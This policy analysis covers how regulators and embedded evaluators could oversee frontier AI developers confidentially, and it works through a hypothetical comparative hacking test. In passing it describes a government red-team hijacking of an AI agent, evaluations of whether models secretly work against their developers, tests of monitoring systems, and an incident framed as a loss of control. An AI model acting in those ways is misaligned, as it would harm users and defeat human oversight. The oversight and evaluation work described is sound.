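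California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They must also confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

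These confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it must publish an anonymized, aggregate summary of incidents each year. The office could use the reports to compare developers, but only roughly. For example, Developer A might write that its unreleased model had shown some hacking ability and that the risk was acceptable, without mentioning that the model had succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts or how the testers had achieved this. The office can't block a model, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

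The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that developers will write one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. His evidence is that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. This doesn't prove that the two documents conflict, but an official who receives only summaries could not easily tell whether they do.

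Developers may also word their reports cautiously because the state they report to can sue them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, and it may not have drawn on confidential reports. But bank supervisors keep examinations out of lawsuits partly so that banks will be candid, and a developer that reports to one part of a state government while another part sues it has the same reason as a bank to say less.

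New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The department has experience of handling firms' secrets, having fined Goldman Sachs over leaked supervisory information. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and the office will publish an annual report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike bank supervision, the act does not place examiners inside the companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported before deciding in 2026 that transparency was no longer enough.

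### Government testing by agreement

Government testers see more of the models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had tested the company's models for more than a year for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version to look for weaknesses.

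The testers found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other defences made them useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

Both bodies can compare developers because they test models from several. The AI Security Institute needed such comparisons to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and described overall trends without ranking the companies. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison that did name companies, between models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and American models. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek models, so CAISI had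 no confidential information to protect.

With so few developers, the timing of a combined result can also reveal whose it is. Suppose an institute publishes the best score on a hacking test each month without naming the developer. If the score jumps from 40 to 60 per cent in a month when only developer A has released a major model, every rival will know whose score it is. The institute could wait until developers B and C had also released models, but then the warning would reach defenders later.

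Neither body can order a developer to hold back a model or repeat a test. They must rely on persuasion, as bank examiners often do, but they lack an examiner's power to escalate. Because the testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a tester's conclusion can decline to send its next model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have no more authority than CAISI, but some now have better access. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has worked with more of the large developers than most evaluators have. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot assessments of frontier risk. It published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites that report as an early use of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for credible outside evaluation.

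On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month by the research organization GovAI, explains why such access is useful. Outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

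Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

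Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- At the first, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish.
- At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute.
- At the third, which only METR has reached so far, it has employee-like access with similar publication rights.

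SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and may receive more access afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

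According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has compared the independent evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison is fair in terms of where the evaluators work and how much they see. But bank examiners answer to the state, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, starting with whether their training rewarded this. It will also assess whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. METR will choose its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest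 run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs.

These assessments are valuable, but they mostly concern how models behave and whether the company would catch misbehaviour. A threshold rule also depends on what a model could do if someone misused it. A model might never try to deceive OpenAI and still be able to break into a hospital's network when a user asks. Of the embedded projects announced so far, SecureBio's review at Anthropic comes closest to checking a capability finding.

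### The dispute over access, payment and publication

Negotiations over the September promises were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. Within days Anthropic softened its position. It told Reuters that experienced evaluators decide their own methods and conclusions, while new ones need its approval to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

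A trade secret may also be the evidence for a finding. Suppose A's model succeeded at 12 of 20 hacking attempts because A's engineers had invented a new training method. If an evaluator removed the method from the report, readers would have only the score and no way to judge whether the test was good. The developer decides what the evaluator may reveal and has an interest in the outcome, whereas a bank supervisor controls the release of its own findings.

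METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already faced this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. A supervisor with a legal right of entry would not face that risk because it would not need an invitation.

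The evaluators set out their conditions in an open letter on 18 September. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want editorial control, private conversations with staff and the same access as senior employees who do similar work. They accept only temporary redactions made for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. They also want protection from lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report.

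OpenAI's agreements fall short of those conditions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee contacts Apollo and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint would probably keep quiet under those terms.

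The rules also restrict publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring stopped working for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo can also describe how redactions affect a report, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would at least learn that something was missing, which they seldom do when a bank examiner finds a problem.

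Three OpenAI employees who had worked on safety said after the company dismissed them that they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI denies that the access is superficial. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

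The dismissed employees may have their own grievances, but the published terms support their main point. An employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues and could not read internal messages would not have ordinary employee access. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, though he welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

How to fund evaluators is another problem. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models at no charge. By contrast, Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. The open letter would exclude evaluators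 that have other significant business with the developer, a condition that a large consultancy may find hard to meet. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused.

Banks also pay for their supervision, since the OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it charters. But a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. A compulsory levy on AI developers, paid into a common fund, would give evaluators much the same protection. The levy would not solve the problem of access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even when nobody says so.

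### Whether evaluators can compare developers

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality terms make it hard for METR to privately compare the companies as a horizontal review compares banks. Boero reports that the team at Anthropic is walled off from its METR colleagues. Developers and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having company employees watch the evaluators work.

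Those rules make it harder for B to learn A's methods, but they also prevent the comparison a regulator would use to judge whether B had tested its model properly. METR employees at A and B could make that comparison only after both reports were public, and only if nobody had redacted the relevant detail.

The open letter asks developers to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's. That would help, particularly if two organizations assessed the same model, but it would not let anyone see several developers' confidential methods together. Only a recipient that developers can't exclude, and that they trust to keep their secrets, could reliably see them all.

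The developers have also tried direct exchange. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI published its results in August and called the exercise the first of its kind. Because the models were already public, neither company had to show a rival what it was about to release, which is the hardest part of the problem.

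### How officials warned the banks about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The officials wanted the banks to take the danger seriously and prepare their defences.

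The bank chiefs needed to know that AI attacks on networks were becoming easier, so that they could fix old software and watch for intruders. The officials could tell them this without revealing the dangerous part of the finding, which was how to make the model carry out an attack. Deciding what to share is harder when the recipient is a rival developer, because it may need the first developer's elicitation method to find out whether its own model is equally capable.

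The meeting also involved less secrecy than a confidential AI regulator would need. Anthropic announced the model's abilities that month, so the officials were adding urgency to a warning that was becoming public anyway. Their authority over the banks let them follow up through ordinary examinations but gave them no power to restrict Anthropic's model. A meeting of a few chief executives also leaves out thousands of smaller banks and every organization outside banking.

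### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei now wants the law to require much of what Anthropic does voluntarily. In June 2026 Anthropic had already proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. According to The Decoder, the rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

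On 30 November he went further, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers it had approved, would test and audit models. The agency could stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed unacceptable risks.
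3. Developers would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successor. The agency could extend the wait.
5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the agency could stop its training or deployment.

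The fifth principle is a threshold rule, and the second would give an agency the power that CAISI and METR lack. But as Mynavi describes them, all five apply to each developer separately, so a finding about A's model would not restrict B. The agency would still need to compare the two developers' tests to make sure that B had not tested its model less thoroughly.

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check the results. Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days between training a record-setting model and using it for research on the next generation's capabilities. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. A company can reverse such measures whenever a rival gets too close, which is a good reason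 to want a law.

Critics doubt the proposals are strong enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and testing but expects developers to game them unless the law specifies who audits the reports and what happens when a report is inadequate. Amodei would let states set stricter rules in most areas and would keep existing liability for harm. Developers would then continue to report to several authorities, so Congress would have to decide whether those authorities could share what they learned.

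### The channels compared

| Channel | From the developer | To rival developers | To the public | Power to order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model and incident reports, with more documents and access on demand | The Act protects trade secrets | A list of systemic-risk models and some summaries | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal risks, and incident reports within 15 days | No dedicated channel | Combined, anonymous incident reports from 2027 | None, but the Attorney General can sue |
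| New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | No dedicated channel | An annual report | The Attorney General can seek fines |
| CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Models, including some before release, by agreement | Mainly what they publish | Combined trends and some named results | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access, with exceptions | Only what it publishes | Findings, with redactions that METR can dispute | None |
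| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Only what they publish | Reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None |
| April 2026 meeting with bank chiefs | Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview | The officials warned banks, not rival developers | News of the meeting | Over the banks, not over Anthropic |

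## A confidential comparison of AI developers, worked through

Bank supervisors can read a firm's internal records and have wide discretion to act on what they find. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes giving officials the same powers over AI companies. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and question employees. They might start by collecting reports and passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

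Wills thinks supervision suits AI because many of the worst risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, so officials need to learn before they write detailed rules. But in the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions.

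*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and make the requirements more specific over time. It assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. That assumption supports letting a supervisor decide whether a developer has tested its model properly. It gives less support to writing an exact capability threshold into law now, although the paper accepts that some requirements could already be rules.

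Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the banking precedent more narrowly. He cites the regulatory supervisors sometimes "embedded along with employees" at banks as a precedent for the embedded evaluators he wants at AI companies. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess a company's models and training, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". This would test each company against its own commitments, but it would not show whether developer B had tested its model as hard as developer A.

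Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an evaluator who works in the developer's offices is an auditor, and that Amodei's plan omits what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body. An evaluator's concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level.

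They would begin with a contract whose stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. This protects the first to sign from falling behind the others. But a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, so they expect a law will eventually be necessary. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing the kind of decisions they recommend, which is a reason for caution about their remedies. Their description of what evaluators lack is accurate, though, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to stop a model.

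Ojha writes in *Please Look Up* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled partly on FINRA, the private regulator that oversees parts of the American securities industry. The AI industry would fund the body but not control it, and developers would submit their models for testing before release. Such a body could compare developers because it would receive models from all of them.

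### Discretion, capture and security

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may use discretion arbitrarily and that firms may not know how to comply. An official comparing AI developers would have to decide whether B's test was thorough enough, and might judge it harshly because B had been difficult about something else. Written standards and a fast appeals process would limit this. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the supervisor record its decisions not to act, so that someone could review them.

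The policy writer Anton Leicht suggests starting even less formally. If something went wrong, a White House official would call the developer and ask it to admit outside investigators. Leicht calls this arrangement objectionable but doubts that Congress will act in time. A phone call might work for investigating one incident. But if officials used one to restrict the whole industry, B would have no written reasons and nothing to appeal.

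A law can also leave officials too little discretion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. An official who must prove that a catastrophe is likely before acting would be much like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who kept looking for more evidence.

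People on several sides of the argument worry about regulatory capture. Wills expects it to be a particular risk in AI because companies have more expertise than the government and pay far better. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them.

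Leicht prefers private evaluators to government staff, partly because the government lacks the expertise and partly because he thinks embedding officials in companies is too intrusive. He concedes that evaluators who get on well with a developer may be reluctant to criticize it. He expects this problem to shrink once the government requires evaluation, since developers could then no longer opt out. Comparing developers would help too. A central panel would notice if the team at B accepted a two-day test while the team at A demanded six weeks, but not if the whole agency had come to sympathize with the industry.

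The security objection is the hardest to answer, because a regulator that compares developers has to collect their secrets in one place. Wills warns that supervisors' access would make them a target for hackers, and intruders have already read the OCC's email. The public summaries that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would leave out the evidence, but a thief would still know where to look for it.

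### A hypothetical review of three developers

In this invented example, Congress has created an AI regulator with access to developers' records and has passed an industry-wide threshold rule based on the earlier hacking test. If any developer's model breaks into the simulated network in at least half of its attempts, every developer must restrict its strongest models to vetted users. The regulator reviews the three frontier developers, A, B and C, every quarter.

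The regulator tells all three the date of the test and the kind of skill it will measure, but not the tasks. Each developer prepares its own model as well as it can and makes 20 attempts while officials watch. A's model succeeds 12 times, B's 3 times and C's 6 times, and each developer knows only its own score.

Before drawing conclusions about the models, the regulator compares how each developer prepared its model for testing. A's testers spent six weeks preparing, let the model run code and trained it on hacking exercises. B's testers spent two days and gave the model plain instructions. C's testers let the model run code but did no further training. A small team of officials who have seen all three methods therefore builds a set-up about as thorough as A's and retests every model with it. A's score stays at 12, B's rises to 8 and C's to 7, so most of the original gap between A and B came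 from differences in testing.

The regulator has to retest every developer in every review, whatever the scores. If it retested only after a model had reached the threshold, B could work out from a retest request that a rival's model had reached it.

It also has to hide the method from B, which is difficult because B's servers would normally record the testers' instructions, and B could recover six weeks of A's work from those logs. The further training would also alter a copy of B's model. One solution is a sealed computer at B's offices. B's engineers would load the model onto it but couldn't read what the testers do with it.

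Even after the retest, the regulator can't be sure that B's model is below the threshold. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would score 8 or lower in about a quarter of 20-attempt tests. If B's model had succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, the regulator could be much more confident, because a model at the threshold would score 40 or lower less than 3 per cent of the time. The uncertainty matters less under an industry-wide rule, since B faces the restriction anyway.

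The regulator then writes to each developer in confidence. It tells A that its model has reached the threshold, and tells B and C that theirs have not and that they must test more thoroughly next time. These letters are harder to write than a bank examiner's. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision* explains that examiners must now describe a deficiency and its remedy clearly enough for "a person of ordinary intelligence" to understand. If the regulator explained that clearly how B should improve its test, it might reveal A's method.

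Finally, the regulator announces that the restriction applies to all three developers until the next review, when the regulator must renew it or let it lapse. The regulator does not say whose model prompted the restriction. A does not lose customers to B for having tested more carefully. This meets a condition in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies. Hospitals and power companies get a warning to prepare for more capable attacks, without details of the method.

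| Step | The regulator learns | A learns | B and C learn | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing yet | The date and the kind of skill | The date and the kind of skill | The date |
| Developers' own test | All the scores and methods | Its score of 12 | Their own scores, 3 for B and 6 for C | Nothing |
| Retest | Scores from equally thorough tests | That its score is still 12 | Their own new scores, 8 for B and 7 for C | Nothing |
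| Private letters | Any objections from the developers | That it has reached the threshold | That they have not, and must test better | Nothing |
| Restriction | Whether each developer complies | Nothing new about its rivals | That at least one rival has reached the threshold | That at least one developer has reached the threshold |

### What the restriction gives away

B can learn a lot about A from the announcement alone. Suppose that before the review B thought A and C each had a 10 per cent chance of having reached the threshold, independently of each other. In 100 such quarters, A would have reached it in 10 and C in 10, including one quarter in which both had. At least one rival would therefore have reached it, and triggered the restriction, in 19 quarters. A would have reached it in 10 of those 19, so when B sees the restriction, its estimate for A rises from 10 to 53 per cent.

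The calculation for any number of rivals is:

*chance that a given rival has crossed = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q))*

Here *p* is the chance B gave each rival beforehand, *n* is the number of rivals, and *q* is the chance that the restriction takes effect for an unrelated reason. In the example, *p* is 10 per cent, *n* is 2 and *q* is zero.

With 29 rivals, B's estimate for any one of them would rise only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. This is partly because B has more suspects, and partly because at least one of the 29 would have crossed in about 95 of every 100 quarters, so B would learn little from seeing the restriction in force. In a larger industry, it would therefore be harder to infer which developers had crossed, but under this rule the restriction would nearly always be in force.

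The 53 per cent figure depends on A and C reaching the threshold independently, which is doubtful because AI developers copy one another and tend to advance together. If A and C always crossed in the same quarter, B would be certain about both as soon as the restriction took effect, so the estimate for two rivals is probably too low.

A regulator could make the announcement less revealing by sometimes imposing the restriction for other reasons. If an unrelated reason arises in 20 per cent of quarters, the restriction takes effect in the 19 quarters when a rival has crossed and in about 16 of the other 81. B's estimate of the chance that A has crossed then rises to only 28 per cent. But in those 16 quarters, all three developers face the restriction although no model has reached the threshold.

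| Chance of an unrelated reason | B's estimate for A | B's estimate that A or C has crossed | Quarters in 100 with a restriction but no crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 28% | 54% | 16 |
| 50% | 17% | 32% | 41 |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 81 |

Restricting companies at random would be hard to defend in court. Restricting them for unrelated reasons would be less wasteful if those reasons justified a restriction on their own, such as a serious theft of a developer's models or a new attack on hospitals. Even then, the extra restrictions would hide only the fact that a rival had crossed. If a restriction always follows a crossing, a quarter with no restriction proves to B that neither rival has crossed.

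The regulator could also withhold B's own result. If B thinks its own model is as likely to have crossed as its rivals', its estimate for A rises to only 37 per cent, because B might itself be the cause. But B could not challenge a result it hadn't seen, and would not know how urgently to strengthen its safeguards.

Fixed review dates are probably a better remedy. If B hears that A finished training a model on Monday, and the restriction arrives on Wednesday, B will suspect A far more than C. If restrictions can begin only at the end of a quarter, after all three developers have taken the test, B no longer has that clue. Fixed dates don't change the 53 per cent, which already assumed that B had no such clue. They also delay the response by six or seven weeks on average. The regulator could avoid this delay for A by privately ordering it to restrict its model at once, although A's customers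 might notice.

A legislature could avoid revealing anything by putting the safeguards themselves on a timetable, so that every developer had to meet a stricter standard each January regardless of test results. This is the last row of the table, in which B learns nothing and the developers face 81 unnecessary quarters. A timetable would make sense for cheap safeguards, such as checking the identity of customers who ask for advanced hacking tools, but not for withholding a model that has turned out to be harmless.

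### Learning that it can be done, and learning how

From the announcement, B learns that a rival's model can break into a company's network, but not how A's testers got it to do so. Knowing that the capability exists lets B stop debating whether current models are good enough and assign engineers to the problem. The formal models of technological races suggest that B might now cut corners if it had been cautious because it thought it was well ahead. B might also take its own testing more seriously, which is what the regulator wants.

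Learning A's method would save B much more work than learning that the capability exists. An industry-wide rule that takes effect only after a developer crosses the threshold can't be enforced without revealing that one has crossed it, but the method can still be kept secret. So the regulator should accept that it will eventually reveal the crossing, and put most of its effort into protecting the method.

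Some parts of the method are less sensitive than others. Any competent tester knows that a model scores higher when it can run code and has more time, so the regulator can publish both as minimum requirements. It can also require further training on relevant exercises without releasing A's. If A's engineers have found an unusual trick, only the small team that compares methods should see it.

The law would have to cover A's own copy of the method as well, because a rule modelled on the one for banks would let A publish it. For biological weapons, the regulator might also need to keep the subject of the test vague, since even the name of the missing skill could help an attacker. For hacking, telling network defenders about the skill is more likely to be worth the risk.

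### Evidence that a common test is feasible

The UK's AI Security Institute has already given models from competing developers the same hacking test. In spring 2026 it reported results from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network so that people or models can practise attacks. Taking over the simulated company requires 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10.

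These results show that a government body can get access to rivals' leading models, build a realistic test and run it under similar conditions. They don't show that one model was better at hacking than the other, because a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck. Ten attempts are also too few to tell reliably whether a model meets a threshold of one half, since a model that succeeds half the time would score 3 or fewer in about 17 per cent of such tests.

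The simulated network also had nobody defending it, so a model that succeeded there might fail against a company with an alert security team. Both developers cooperated when the results could not trigger a legal restriction. If the institute's score decided whether OpenAI could sell a model, the company would have a reason to supply a version that did badly. The institute published the scores under the companies' names, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether a comparison can be kept secret.

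### Company thresholds that do not match

Developers already have their own thresholds, but a regulator could not simply collect their conclusions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In June, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

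OpenAI's model had reached a threshold and Anthropic's had not, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's was more dangerous. One threshold is about hacking and the other about weapons, so the two announcements don't show which model is better at either. The companies may also require different amounts of evidence. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A company that treats a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out will report more crossings than one that waits for proof, even if their models are identical.

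The regulator would need one threshold for each danger, with a stated test and standard of proof. Legislative proposals have tended to neglect this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 describes the pre-emption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods and threshold definitions on which the rest of the scheme depends. Developers could keep their own thresholds for internal decisions, and the regulator could learn from them, but a legal restriction should not depend on which company defined the threshold.

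### Where AI differs from banking

Anonymity protects banks better than AI developers because there are more banks. If the regulator sent B an anonymous list of the three retest scores, B would recognize its own 8 and know that its rivals had scored 12 and 7. A rumour about A's large testing team would be enough for B to guess which score was A's. The regulator could instead tell B only whether its testing met the minimum standard, but then B could not check whether the regulator had treated it like its rivals. Allowing banks to make that check is one purpose of the comparisons that the Federal Reserve now gives them.

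AI also changes faster than bank supervisors usually work. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and it named one as Critical, the next level up, about seven months later. Officials spent about as long drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank and still hadn't finished it when the bank failed. An annual test like the Federal Reserve's would be too slow for AI, and even a quarterly one could miss a model that a developer trained and used internally between reviews.

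Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A long check is not necessarily a good one, so they don't treat the comparison as a measure of safety. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts its next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last. In the hypothetical review, the regulator could refuse to let A begin training a successor until the retest was complete. This strong power would give A a good reason to help the regulator finish quickly.

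A bank needs a charter to operate, and usually deposit insurance too, so its supervisor can threaten to close it. An AI developer in the United States has no equivalent to lose, which is why Wills's proposal begins by making supervision a condition of training large models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A licence for the whole company would fit that approach and give the regulator something to withdraw. But withdrawing it over one dangerous model would also cut off customers who use the company's harmless ones. The regulator would have to rely mostly on restricting individual models, as bank supervisors rely mostly on powers short of closing a bank.

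Foreign developers would be outside the review unless their governments cooperated or the law applied to them. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that some direct regulation of foreign companies is probably necessary, but that a well-designed national law can also influence them by setting an example. Banking has the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards. Members of a similar committee for AI could agree on a common hacking test without exchanging their developers' methods. Restrictions would be harder to agree on, since Amodei and many others in the American industry are unwilling to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

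Verification across borders would also be difficult. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This matters more for limits on training than on released models. Anyone can test a foreign model after its release, as American testers did with DeepSeek's, but they can't tell what its developer is keeping back.

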